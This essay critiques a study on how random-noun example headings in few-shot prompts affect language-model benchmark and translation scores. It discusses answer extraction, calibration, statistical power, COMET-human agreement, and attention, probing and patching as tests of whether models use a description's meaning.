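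Their transfer tests support the same conclusion. On GSM8K, OLMo scored 89.66% with a spurious prompt found on that benchmark and 84.80% with one found on another mathematics benchmark. With a prompt found on MedQA, a multiple-choice medical exam, OLMo scored 14.21% and Qwen3.5 0.8B scored 0.13%. A model that follows a rule to finish with an option letter will fail nearly every problem whose answer is a number, however well it can calculate.

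However, the answer rule cannot explain all of the improvement. Batorski and colleagues split the prompts for Qwen3.5 0.8B into components and tested them on MuSR, a set of puzzles that includes murder mysteries. With the rule alone, the model scored close to chance. Adding a duty, a tone of voice and a role raised the score substantially, and adding a prohibition raised it again, although two other components lowered it. The test seems to have had only about 50 questions, so a single question changes the score by about two percentage points, and the exact order of the components deserves little weight.

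### Answers that are easier to extract

A benchmark score combines two things, whether the model has the right answer and whether the scoring program recognises it. Let r be the share of replies from which the program can extract an answer, and a the accuracy among those replies. If the program counts every other reply as wrong, the score is

S = r · a.

Suppose a model is right in 60% of its readable replies. It scores 30% if half of its replies are readable, and 54% if 90% are. A heading that raised the readable share from 50% to 90%, by leading the model to copy the examples' answer format more faithfully, would add 24 points without improving the model's reasoning.

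Mistral's result on Date looks like such a case. Under the plain prompt, Mistral and Llama 2 scored so low that their bars do not show on the chart, but both had visible scores with the random-noun prompt. A random noun such as "spokeswoman" cannot have taught Mistral how to calculate dates. The benchmark uses the format 05/20/2021, so "May 20, 2021" may well count as an error even though it is the same day. Since a nonsensical heading was enough to raise the score from near zero, r was probably close to zero under the plain prompt, but we can't confirm this without the replies.

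Llama 2 provides more direct evidence, though in its case the random nouns hurt performance. On Logical Fallacy, the random-noun prompt led it to reply almost always with emojis. On Sports, it produced questions like "plausible or implausible?", apparently picking up words from the instruction, which had asked for yes or no. Tang and colleagues report that most of its answers were therefore wrong. Both test sets had equal numbers of the two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. Scores below that level indicate that Llama 2 had stopped answering in the required form, not that it reasoned poorly or knew little about sport.

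So the same headings can fix the form of the replies on one task and ruin it on another. Tang and colleagues leave the emojis for later work to explain, but the emojis may be the best clue in this half of the study to why a nonsensical description helps.

Other research shows that the scoring method can have a large effect on results. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 differently worded prompts each. They scored the results with the usual rigid methods, which match extracted text or compare the probabilities of the answer options. They then had another language model judge whether each written reply meant the same as the correct answer. On a science test with four options per question, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy under rigid scoring ranged from 25%, which is chance, to 90%, depending on the prompt. The standard deviation across prompts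 was 28 points with rigid scoring and half a point with the judge.

Their results for two older models are especially relevant, because these are close relatives of the ones that Tang's group used:

| Model | Scoring | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Rigid | 37.06% | 14.13 points |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Judge | 55.87% | 1.82 points |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | Rigid | 61.25% | 3.89 points |
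| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | Judge | 62.91% | 0.98 points |

Changing the scoring method cut the standard deviation by 87% for Llama 2 and 75% for Mistral, and raised Llama 2's average by nearly 19 points. Hua and colleagues' conclusion that sensitivity to prompts is largely an artefact of evaluation goes a little too far given their own data. Human annotators checked replies to 300 questions under all 12 prompts, and for 27% of the questions the answer was right under some prompts and wrong under others. On GPQA the figure was 48%. Wording changed individual answers, but the changes mostly cancelled out in the average.

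Seleznyov and colleagues also varied the scoring method. With exact matching, the model wrote out its answer, which counted only if it matched the expected text exactly. With ranking, a program picked the permitted answer to which the model gave the highest probability, so no reply could have the wrong form. For Gemma 2 9B, two standard deviations across formats came to 32 points with exact matching and 3 points with ranking. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 11 and 6. The models in Tang's experiment must have written free replies, since ranking "Valid" against "Invalid" could not produce an emoji.

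This account also fits the flat results on GPT-3.5. A model that already answers in the right form has an r close to 1, so a heading can't raise it much. More recent large models are similarly steady across formats. On the ten tasks where Llama 3.1 8B had a spread of 16.1 points, Seleznyov and colleagues measured 4.5 for DeepSeek V3 and 3.2 for GPT-4.1, though the spread on single tasks could still reach 8 to 10 points. GPT-4o's collapse with the question mark shows that even a large model can do badly with a particular format. None of these format tests included a leading model of 2026.

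Extraction explains less about translation. COMET has no list of permitted answers and gives some credit to any text that resembles a translation, so a good translation in a slightly wrong format does not score zero. A model would lose points if it invented another German sentence after finishing its translation. Headings might discourage that, but nobody has reported checking. The random nouns may have helped translation and the nine benchmarks for different reasons.

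### A shift in the default answer

A prompt can also make a model more likely to give a particular answer regardless of the question. If a heading adds the same amount to the log-odds of "yes" on every question, the model will switch to "yes" on questions where it had slightly favoured "no". This can raise or lower the score even though the model has learned nothing about the questions.

A correction called batch calibration, one of the methods that Seleznyov and colleagues compared, removes exactly this kind of shift. It averages the log-probability of each answer y over a batch of B questions and subtracts the average before choosing:

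ŷᵢ = argmax_y [ log p(y | xᵢ, C) − (1/B) Σⱼ log p(y | xⱼ, C) ].

Here xᵢ is the question and C is the rest of the prompt. If C adds a constant to one answer's log-probability, that constant appears in both terms and cancels out. The correction raised average accuracy on all eight open models and significantly reduced the spread between formats on six of them. Part of the effect of format on these models must therefore be a general bias towards certain answers rather than a change in how well they distinguish between questions. The method assumes that the answers are about equally common, and it did badly when 90% of the questions had the same answer.

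The shift matters most for the claim by Tang and colleagues that the random-noun prompt can alleviate hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up. They base this claim on Known Unknowns, which offers a specific answer and "Unknown" for each question, such as how many fish birds ate in the year 2100 BCE. A prompt that made a model choose "Unknown" more often would gain points on the unanswerable questions and lose them on the answerable ones. The total score could rise even if the model were no better at recognising which questions are unanswerable. Separate scores for the two kinds of question would show whether that happened.

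### The missing control

Most of these explanations could be tested with two more prompts on the nine benchmarks. One would keep only the final line. The other would keep that line and put the bare heading "Examples:" above each pair, with no noun and nothing about similarity, a control that the translation ablations lacked too. With both prompts, the total gain would split into three parts:

S(random nouns) − S(plain) = [S(random nouns) − S(two bare headings)] + [S(two bare headings) − S(final line)] + [S(final line) − S(plain)].

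The last bracket is the effect of "Consider the following question." The middle one is the effect of dividing the examples under headings. The first is the effect of the words "with similar opportunist" themselves, which could easily be negative. If the headings help more than those words hurt, the published comparison would show only the net gain.

Scoring each reply twice, by exact matching and by a judge, would also test the extraction account. If the headings mainly make answers easier to extract, most of the gain should vanish under the judge. Any remaining gain would have to come from better answers, and a further test could check whether two bare headings produce it just as well. If they do, a user can write "Examples:" twice and omit random nouns such as "opportunist".

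## Could the experiment have detected an effect of meaning?

False descriptions did not lower the translation scores. This does not imply that the models ignored the meaning unless a model that used it would have scored visibly lower with false descriptions. Tang and colleagues did not test that premise, but their published numbers allow a rough check. For the premise to hold, the altered descriptions must be clearly false, the true ones must offer some benefit, and the scores must be precise enough to show the loss of that benefit.

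### How false the altered descriptions were

The swap put "Examples with similar words" above the sentences chosen for their syntax, but BM25 had already selected those sentences for their words, so the description could still fit them. In an earlier paper, *SCOI*, Tang, Wang and Wu (2024) gave XGLM a German sentence about Bush telling an audience about *der Ausweitung des Handels in Asien* ("the expansion of trade in Asia"), with two examples chosen for syntax and two for words. One of the syntax examples shares the nouns *Ausweitung* and *Asien* with the test sentence. One of the word examples also shares two nouns with it, and the other shares one. A reader could not tell from the vocabulary which pair the description "similar words" belonged to. *SCOI*'s selection method differs somewhat from the later study's, but it also re-ranked BM25's top 100.

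This overlap shrinks any effect that the swap could reveal. Suppose that a correct description is worth 0.5 points to a model that uses it, and that each description fits the wrong pair 70% as well as the right one. Swapping them then removes only 30% of the benefit, or 0.15 points. (Both numbers are invented.)

The "different" prompt has a similar weakness. Any two sentences differ somewhat in words and structure, so "Examples with different words" is rarely clearly false. The descriptions also don't specify what the examples are similar to. A model could take "similar words" to mean that the two examples resemble each other, which may be true or false regardless of the test sentence.

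This objection mostly doesn't apply to the random nouns, because "similar opportunist" is not even partly true of a sentence about trade. But random nouns only remove a hint, so what the test can detect depends on how much the true nouns could have helped.

### How much a true description could add

Choosing examples by BM25 instead of at random raised the plain prompt's score by 0.93 COMET points on XGLM and 0.85 on Alpaca. A description adds no translated sentences and only explains why the existing examples were chosen, so it can hardly raise the score more than the choice itself did.

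The earlier paper's results also suggest a narrow range of scores. Alpaca scored 53.71 with no examples and 55.27 with four random ones, a gain of 1.56 points from four complete translations. The best selection method in that comparison, a scorer that needs separate training for each language pair, reached 57.59. Even ideal descriptions would have accounted for only part of a difference of two or three points.

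This limit is not strict, because a description could in principle help a model use information it would otherwise neglect, and Alpaca may have neglected some. With the syntax-based pair first, Alpaca's plain-prompt score was only 0.07 above its score with random examples, although the same four sentences gained 0.76 in the other order. XGLM gained more from the mixed examples, scoring 2.1 points higher than with random ones, but it had not been trained to follow instructions. For a model that does use the descriptions, it seems reasonable to expect a content effect of a few tenths of a point, while an effect of two points would be astonishing.

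### Order as a yardstick

Reversing the two pairs of examples in a prompt without descriptions changed Alpaca's score by 0.69 points. A gap of 0.3 between two prompts with different descriptions could therefore come from almost any incidental feature of the wording.

More test sentences would not remove this kind of noise. The quirks of single random nouns should mostly cancel over a thousand pairs, but the true description had only one wording, "similar words" and "similar syntax", so any quirk of those two phrases affects every translation made with it. If Alpaca happens to do slightly worse after the word "syntax", for reasons unrelated to its meaning, the true prompt's score will be lower as a result. Averaging out such effects would have required several true wordings, such as "similar vocabulary" or "similar sentence structure".

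The choice of random examples also adds noise. XGLM with the plain prompt and random examples averages 54.45 in one of the group's papers and 54.07 in the other, each over three random draws. The 0.38 gap is probably due to different draws, and it is about as large as the content effects in question.

### A paired test

Tang and colleagues report average gains without significance tests or measures of variation. The comparisons between descriptions are therefore comparisons of bare averages.

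Such tests are useful even when a model is deterministic, though determinism is a common reason for leaving them out. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. In the earlier paper, Tang and colleagues switched off random sampling, so running a prompt twice would give the same translations. This removes prediction noise but not data noise. If one deterministic model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52, a different hundred questions could easily reverse the order. Data noise matters here because a claim about what language models do with descriptions is meant to cover more than the 1,012 sentences in the test set.

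Every prompt in the translation experiment ran on the same sentences, which permits a paired test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the formulas. For each sentence i, subtract the score under the control prompt from the score under the true prompt:

dᵢ = sᵢ(true) − sᵢ(control).

The mean of these differences, d̄, is the content effect. If s_d is their standard deviation and n the number of sentences, then

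SE = s_d / √n,  z = d̄ / SE,

and the 95% confidence interval is d̄ ± 1.96 · SE. By the usual convention, the difference is significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

Pairing helps because sentences vary in difficulty. A sentence full of rare idioms scores low under both prompts, and subtraction removes that shared part. If the two sets of scores have the same standard deviation σ and a correlation r, then

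s_d² = 2σ² · (1 − r).

With r = 0.9, which is plausible for two prompts that differ in a pair of nouns, the variance is a tenth of what it would be if the prompts had run on different sentences. The group already had the scores, so the test would have required no more translations.

### The smallest detectable difference

A test can also fail to find an effect that exists. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, examined how often this is likely in language research. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real effect of a given size, and researchers usually want at least 80%. For machine translation, Card and colleagues estimated that a test set of 2,000 sentences gives about 75% power to detect a one-point difference in BLEU, an older metric that counts matching word sequences. The translation study had only 1,000 sentences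 in each direction.

For a paired test at the usual 5% level, the smallest difference that it detects with 80% power is

δ_min = (1.96 + 0.84) · s_d / √n.

Take n = 1,012 and assume that s_d is 20 COMET points. That spread is an assumption for the sake of the example, not a figure from the study. Then

SE = 20 / √1,012 ≈ 0.63,  δ_min = 2.80 · 0.63 ≈ 1.76.

In a single translation direction, the test would reliably detect only a content effect about twice as large as Alpaca's whole gain from BM25.

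Averaging over six directions reduces the standard error. If the six sets of differences were independent, it would fall by a factor of √6 to 0.26, and δ_min would fall to 0.72. They are probably not independent, because all six directions use the same 1,012 sentences in different languages. Miller gives the example of MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems that each appear in several languages. Treating the versions as separate questions gave a standard error of 0.86 percentage points, while grouping them by problem gave 1.62. If the differences for one sentence in the translation study have a correlation of 0.2 between any two directions, which is again an assumption, the standard error becomes 0.36 and δ_min about 1.0.

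The assumed spread may be too large, because two prompts that differ only in their nouns will often produce identical translations, which give a difference of zero. Halving the spread to 10 halves every figure, so δ_min becomes 0.5, which is still more than a few tenths of a point.

These calculations start from hypothetical effects. Card and colleagues recommend this approach and warn against calculating power from the difference observed in an experiment.

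Low power also makes the ranking of the prompts unreliable. Suppose the true description is 0.2 points better than each of the four altered ones, with a standard error of 0.36 for each comparison and independent errors between prompts. At least one altered prompt would then score higher than the true one about 58% of the time. Over the four combinations of a model and a mixed set of examples, we'd expect that to happen 2.3 times, and it happened at least three times. We'd therefore expect to see nearly the same pattern whether meaning had a small benefit or none.

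Small gaps between neighbours in a ranking are often not statistically significant. The paper that introduces *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, re-analyses a public comparison of several models. A third of the gaps between adjacent ranks were not significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

### What a COMET difference means to a reader

COMET scores can go above 100 or below zero. *An Automatic Evaluation of the WMT22 General Machine Translation Task* (2022) reports that one system translating from Ukrainian into Czech scored 104.9 with the version of COMET that Tang's group used. XGLM without examples scored −123.67 from English into Russian, possibly because it sometimes wrote in the wrong language.

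A more useful way to judge a difference is to ask whether people would see it. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, took 6,530 pairs of translation systems that human judges had rated. They sorted the pairs by the difference in COMET score. At each size of difference, they took the 300 nearest pairs and counted how often the judges preferred the same system as COMET, then fitted a smooth curve to the results. An agreement of 50% would be no better than tossing a coin. These are their figures for the version of COMET in the translation study, next to differences of about the same size from that study:

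| COMET difference | Agreement with human ranking | Similar difference in the translation study |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 55% | |
| 0.65 | 60% | Reversing the two pairs on Alpaca (0.69) |
| 0.96 | 65% | BM25 instead of random examples on XGLM (0.93) and Alpaca (0.85) |
| 1.29 | 70% | Syntax-based instead of random examples on XGLM (1.45) |
| 2.10 | 80% | Mixed instead of random examples on XGLM (2.1) |
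| 3.45 | 90% | |

So human judges would confirm even the gain from choosing examples with BM25 only about two times in three. They would confirm a content effect of 0.2 only about half the time.

The percentages are only a guide, because Kocmi and colleagues averaged them over many languages and hardly any of the systems were large language models. They also concern which of two systems is better overall, so 65% agreement does not mean that readers notice an improvement in 65% of sentences.

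Statistical significance depends on the size of the test set as well as the size of the effect. Kocmi and colleagues compared the same pairs of systems on increasingly large test sets. The average difference in score stayed about the same, but the p-value (the probability of a difference at least that large if chance were the only cause) kept falling. With enough sentences, a content effect of 0.1 would become significant without becoming any more visible.

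COMET might also miss some of the effects of a description. For the sentence about trade in Asia, XGLM wrote "that trade in Asia had been expanded" with BM25 examples and "the expansion of trade in Asia" with the examples that also covered syntax. The second version keeps the German noun phrase, a change that a model might make if it used the meaning of "similar syntax". Because COMET measures overall quality, it may rate two such translations almost equally. A check on sentence structure would be a more sensitive test of that description.

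### Testing for equivalence

An ordinary test can't show that a description's meaning makes no difference, because a non-significant result may only reflect a lack of data. An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first chooses a margin Δ, the largest difference that would count as negligible, and then tries to reject the hypothesis that the real difference is at least that large in either direction. At the 5% level, this requires

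(d̄ + Δ) / SE > 1.645 and (d̄ − Δ) / SE < −1.645.

In other words, the 90% confidence interval has to lie entirely between −Δ and +Δ.

Suppose we choose Δ = 0.65, the difference at which people agree with COMET 60% of the time, and keep the assumed spread of 20. In a single direction, the interval extends 1.03 points on either side of the mean, so the test could not establish equivalence whatever the result. For the average over six directions, with the correlation of 0.2, the interval extends 0.60 points on either side, so the test would establish equivalence only if the observed content effect were within about 0.05 of zero. Some of the real gaps may be larger than that.

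The right margin depends on the claim. A margin of 0.65 suits the advice that users need not bother to write accurate descriptions. It does not suit the claim that the model makes no use of their meaning, because 0.65 is about three quarters of Alpaca's gain from BM25, and a model could draw a good deal of help from the descriptions and still pass. A margin of 0.2 would be more appropriate. To have an 80% chance of passing at that margin when the real difference is zero, an experiment needs

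n = [(1.645 + 1.28) · 20 / 0.2]² ≈ 86,000

independent sentence-level differences. Each comparison in the translation study had 6,072, and they were not independent.

Recent evaluation work has begun to include such tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adapts a design from a study of how methods for speeding up models affect their output. That design fixed its equivalence bounds in advance and included a null test, which compares two samples from the same model, and positive controls, which are changes with a known effect that the method should detect.

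The translation study reports neither a null test nor a positive control, though both would fit its experiment. For a null test, the group could have run the random-noun prompt twice with different nouns. The gap between the two scores would have shown how much the choice of words matters when none of them is informative. For a positive control, the group could have altered a description whose truth is known to matter to the answer. If the scores had stayed the same there too, that would have shown that the experiment was insensitive.

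### What an average over six directions can hide

Averaging over six translation directions could also hide content effects with opposite signs. The group's earlier paper gives scores for each direction, and they show that the choice of examples had effects of this kind:

| Direction | Alpaca: BM25 minus random examples | XGLM: syntax-based minus BM25 examples |
|---|---|---|
| German to English | −0.63 | +0.94 |
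| French to English | −0.23 | −0.57 |
| Russian to English | +1.05 | +1.23 |
| English to German | +1.05 | −0.91 |
| English to French | +0.76 | −0.79 |
| English to Russian | +4.02 | +1.91 |
| Average | +1.00 | +0.30 |

On Alpaca, English to Russian accounts for two thirds of the average gain from BM25. Without that direction, the average gain would be 0.40. On XGLM, the syntax-based examples were better than BM25's in three directions and worse in the other three.

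A model that understood "Examples with similar syntax" might rely more on the sentences below it when working out the structure of its translation. If those sentences are a better guide than the word-based ones in three directions and a worse one in the other three, relying on them more would raise some scores and lower others. The average change could then be near zero even though the description's meaning had changed the translations in every direction.

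Gains and losses may also have cancelled out when reversing the pairs changed XGLM's average by only 0.01. In the earlier paper, Tang and colleagues compared choosing the first example by syntax with choosing it by words, which affects both the order and the selection. The average changed by only 0.15, but the changes in individual directions ranged from −0.60 to +0.84, and their average size, ignoring the sign, was 0.52.

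Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) raise other objections to such averages in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*. COMET scores have a different range in each direction, so a one-point difference in English to Russian may not mean the same as one in French to English, and a single outlying direction can dominate the average. They suggest also reporting the number of directions in which each system wins. If the true prompt won in all six directions, that would be informative even if every margin were small. If it won in only three, we couldn't tell whether the descriptions had opposite effects in different directions or no effect.

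### What the repetition adds

The comparisons are stronger evidence together than any one of them is alone. The ensemble prompts beat the plain prompt in most cases, across five ways of choosing examples and two quite different models. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce gains this regularly, even given that all the comparisons use the same sentences.

However, most of that repetition concerns the presence effect. Only the mixed examples had a fully true description, so the content effect could be measured in just four combinations, two on each model.

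Four combinations are enough to rule out a large content effect for XGLM and Alpaca, at least with descriptions as vague as these. If true descriptions consistently improved these translations by a full point over altered ones, then under the same assumptions (a standard error of 0.36), an altered prompt would score higher than the true one in about 1% of combinations. This happened in three of the four. The experiment could therefore have detected an effect of a full point, which is larger than there was reason to expect, but probably not one of a few tenths of a point.

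The missing precision hardly matters to somebody who only wants better translations, because human judges would barely notice a gain of 0.2 points. But even a gain that small would show that the models were using the meaning of the descriptions, if that meaning produced it.

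## Does the model's internal activity show whether it reads the description?

A model could use a description's meaning without detectably changing its translation score, but its internal activity might still show that use. Tang and colleagues measured attention weights to look for this, and concluded that in most cases it makes little difference to the models which nouns the descriptions contain. The measurements are useful, but the conclusion depends on an assumption about attention that is probably wrong.

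### Attention weights

XGLM and Alpaca keep a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token in the prompt, and update these states in 32 successive layers. Within each layer, components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. For the token it is updating, a head computes a score sⱼ for each token so far and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

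αⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sₘ).

The head also transforms each token's hidden state xⱼ into a vector f(xⱼ). Its output is the weighted sum

y = Σⱼ αⱼ · f(xⱼ).

Here is an example with three tokens and invented scores and vector lengths:

| Token | Score | Attention weight | Length of f(x) | Weight × length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate | 2 | 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| words | 1 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.24 |
| vier | 0 | 0.09 | 3 | 0.27 |

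"Translate" receives two thirds of the attention but contributes least to the output because its vector is so short. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern in BERT, an older Google model that fills in missing words. BERT gave very high weights to punctuation and to the special tokens that separate passages, but the vectors of those tokens were short enough to cancel most of the effect.

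### What Tang and colleagues measured

The group compared the true prompt ("words" and "syntax") with the random-noun prompt. If a model cared about the descriptions, they reasoned, it should give much more attention to the meaningful nouns than to the meaningless ones. The first version of the study reported weights from XGLM's last layer, averaged over all heads and all six translation directions. The "target" is the last token of the prompt, where the model starts to produce its translation. The weights are in units of 0.0001:

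| Attention | Real nouns | Random nouns |
|---|---|---|
| From the target to the first noun | 10.41 | 18.49 |
| From the target to the second noun | 10.89 | 18.24 |
| From the first pair of examples to the first noun | 69.03 | 60.63 |

The random nouns received 78% and 67% more attention from the target than the real ones did, but the real noun received 14% more from the first pair of examples.

The final version covers all 32 layers, for prompts with word-based examples first and syntax-based examples second. In most comparisons on XGLM, the real nouns received no more attention than the random ones. The exception was attention from the target to the first noun, which was higher for the real noun in the early layers and lower in the late ones. In Alpaca, attention from the target followed a similar pattern, while attention from the examples was about the same for both kinds of noun. Tang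 and colleagues suggest that the models may attend to the meaningful noun while processing the context and then gradually forget it as they generate the translation.

### Does less attention mean indifference?

A model that treated all nouns alike would give real and random ones about the same attention. XGLM gave them quite different amounts, so it distinguished between them in some way. The first version of the study suggested that the nonsense had confused the model. That is a reasonable guess, since people also look longer at a word that doesn't belong in a sentence, but it undermines the argument, because "similar spokeswoman" could hardly confuse a model that ignored what the noun was.

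The test also assumes that the target must keep attending to a useful noun in the deep layers, but there is direct evidence against this for translation. In *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models*, Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024) gave models an instruction and five translated examples, then blocked all attention to them from a chosen layer onwards. If a model still translated well, it must already have extracted the information it needed from them. In two 32-layer LLaMA models, relatives of Alpaca, the researchers could block attention from about layer 14 when translating French into English, and from about layer 18 in the other direction, with little loss in quality. Blocking it a few layers earlier could lower the BLEU score by more than 20 points. The models still needed to attend to the sentence they were translating. When the researchers blocked attention to that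 as well, the LLaMA model's translations never fully recovered.

By the last layer, then, the model's attention to earlier parts of the prompt may have little to do with whether it used them. The model could equally have already moved the information elsewhere, rather than forgotten it as Tang and colleagues suggest. However, Sia and colleagues did not test XGLM, and they measured only whether a model recognised the task, so the descriptions could still have a subtler effect in later layers.

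The information might not travel directly from the noun to the target. A description is about the examples below it, so the obvious route is from the noun to the examples and then to the translation. The 14% advantage for the real noun would be the relevant figure for that route, but I would not make much of it, because the later layer-by-layer analysis found no such advantage in most cases.

### Other reasons for the difference

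Even if attention were a good measure of use, several features of the nouns and the averages could have shifted these figures.

Most random nouns are rarer than "words". Kobayashi and colleagues found that rarer words had longer vectors in BERT, with a rank correlation of 0.75 (1 would mean the two orderings matched perfectly). Attention weights had almost no correlation with rarity overall, but a modest correlation of 0.28 when they left out punctuation and special tokens. If XGLM behaves similarly, "spokeswoman" would get somewhat more attention than "words" just because it is rarer.

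Long or rare nouns also take up several tokens, and the first version of the study counted attention only to the first. This is a serious problem because the model processes text from left to right. If a noun is split into "spokes" and "woman", the hidden state at "spokes" cannot contain anything about "woman", which comes later. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) found that models assemble the meaning of a split word at its last token, mostly in the early and middle layers. They took the hidden state at that token from Llama 2 7B and inserted it into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat a word. With states from layers 5 to 7, the model produced the complete original word in up to 64% of cases. Attention to the first token of a split random noun is therefore attention to a fragment, while "words" may well be a single token that holds its whole meaning.

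Averaging over heads can hide the few that matter. LLaMA 7B has 32 heads in each layer. If one of them gave the real noun, "words", a weight of 0.02 and the other 31 gave it 0.0005, the average would be 0.0011, or 11 in the units of the table. A random noun that received 0.0018 from every head would have a higher average, even though one head gave "words" about 11 times as much weight as any head gave the random noun.

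The last problem is that attention weights must add up to 1, and many models put a large share on the first few tokens of a prompt, whatever those are. This pattern, known as an attention sink, leaves less attention for the other tokens. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, found that an ordinary token 80 positions back received a weight between 0.0011 and 0.0021 in several small models, while an equal split over 80 tokens would have given it 0.0125. XGLM's weights for both kinds of noun are in about the same range as those measurements, so neither kind seems to have received special attention from the target.

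Small changes in the sink's share of attention can then cause large relative changes in the attention to other tokens. If the first tokens took 90% of the attention in one prompt and 82% in another, the share left for all other tokens would rise from 10% to 18%, and each would on average receive 80% more. That is about the size of the increase for the random nouns. Nobody has reported whether this happened in XGLM. One could check by comparing the attention to a word that is the same in both prompts, such as "similar". If it also rose by 70% or 80%, the increase would not be specific to the nouns.

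### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested recurrent networks, an older design that processes text one word at a time. If the weights identified the words responsible for an answer, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the output changes when the word is removed. The agreement was weak, and on IMDb film reviews the rank correlation between a word's attention weight and the effect of removing it was about 0.3.

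Jain and Wallace also searched for different attention weights that would leave the network's answer unchanged. For one hostile review, the network put most of its attention on "waste" and gave a score of 0.01, meaning the review was almost certainly negative. With nearly all the attention moved to "was", the score was still 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed the score by only 0.006.

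Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but rejected the conclusion Jain and Wallace drew from their search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text and left the rest of the network alone, although a network learns its attention weights together with everything else. Alternative weights can exist without explaining what the network did as well as the original ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained complete networks to give similar answers with different attention, and the attention differed less than in Jain and Wallace's search. They then used the weights in a simpler network that processed each word without its neighbours. On the film reviews, it scored 0.905 out of 1 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones. The original weights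 evidently contained information about which words mattered.

*Attention is not not Explanation* treats attention as one possible explanation among several, which seems right to me. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) analyses the question mathematically and reports that neither side has definitive theoretical support. But even the more favourable view does little to support the argument from XGLM's attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter's networks had a single attention layer just before the answer, so its weights affected the answer fairly directly. XGLM has 32 layers, each with many heads, and a noun's information can reach the answer by many routes.

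Dangal and Shakya studied the same question in modern text-generating models by changing the attention directly. They added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, which raised the attention to these tokens by 16% to 24%. Predictions did not improve for GPT-2 or a LLaMA model with about 1 billion weights. They seemed to get slightly worse for a LLaMA model with 3 billion weights, and the effects on OPT roughly cancelled out. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly describes what a model does without controlling it. This conclusion is a little too strong, since they changed every head in every layer by the same amount and did only two runs on each LLaMA model. Still, the results are a good reason not to treat higher average attention as greater influence.

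### Probing

It is more useful to know whether the parts of the model that produce the translation contain information about the description than to know where the attention goes. Probing tests for this information by checking whether a simple classifier can predict some property from the hidden states alone.

Kaplan and colleagues used a probe to test whether Llama 2 distinguishes words from non-words. They took 10,000 English words of several tokens each and made non-words by shuffling the tokens. The probe used the hidden state of the last token to tell the two apart with up to 89% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. It might have succeeded only because some tokens often occur together, so they repeated the test on the second-to-last token, before the word was complete. Accuracy fell to 61%, which suggests that the first result did depend on a complete word.

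For the translation prompt, the useful places to probe are the target and the examples below the heading. Probing the noun itself would be pointless because the hidden states of "syntax" and "words" obviously differ. If a classifier could predict the description from the hidden states of the examples, the description would have affected how the model processed those examples.

The classifier might still be detecting the word "syntax" rather than its meaning. Researchers could check this by training it on "similar words" and "similar syntax" and testing it on paraphrases such as "shared vocabulary" and "the same sentence structure". In a similar study of task instructions, *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 versions of each of several instructions and found that the hidden states for versions of the same instruction clustered together.

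However, a successful probe would not establish that the model uses the information, because a hidden state can contain a lot that never affects the answer. *Beyond Prediction* (2026), a study of which parts of a concept models pick up from examples, argues more generally that being able to decode task information does not show which parts of the task the model has recovered in its behaviour.

### Activation patching

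Activation patching tests for use more directly. A researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies a hidden state from the first run into the second, and checks whether the answer changes. In the translation experiment, the second run could be the random-noun prompt, with a state copied from the heading "Examples with similar words:". If y is the human translation, the effect of the copied state is

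E = log p(y | random-noun prompt with the copied state) − log p(y | random-noun prompt).

A positive E means that the copied state made the correct translation more likely. Any copied state may disturb the model, so the experiment would need a control that copies the state from a prompt with a different random noun. It would show an effect of the meaning of "words" only if copying that word's state raised the probability of the correct translation more than the control did. This measure is much more sensitive than COMET, because a probability can change a little even when the wording of the translation stays the same.

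Replacing every hidden state of the heading would have the same effect as replacing the heading itself, which Tang and colleagues had already done. But patching also lets researchers replace only some of the states. For example, the meaning of "words" might help through its effect on the examples while the word's direct effect on the target does harm. Changing the whole heading would show only the sum of these two effects.

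The choice of which hidden states to replace matters. Bigoulaeva and colleagues found that models condense an instruction into the hidden state of its last token, which was a full stop or a colon in their prompts, before reading the question. When the researchers copied the states from that token into a filler token in front of a question without the instruction, the correct answer moved up the model's ranking of possible next tokens. Each heading in the translation prompt also ends in a colon. A model might gather the meaning of "Examples with similar words:" there, and later tokens could then get it from the colon without attending to the noun, which measuring attention to the nouns would miss.

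Several layers may also have to change together. When Bigoulaeva and colleagues copied the states of two layers at once, the effect was larger than the sum of the two separate effects. For a task that asked whether an animal can fly, copying layers 3 and 7 together worked well, but copying either one alone did much less. A test that copied one layer at a time could therefore find almost no effect even if the description mattered.

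### Instructions and examples inside the model

Researchers have used patching to compare how models represent a task when they get it from an instruction and when they get it from examples, but no one has reported using it to test the descriptions in Tang's prompts. The comparison is relevant because a description can help only by changing what the model does with examples. That would be harder to explain if models handled instructions and examples in entirely separate ways.

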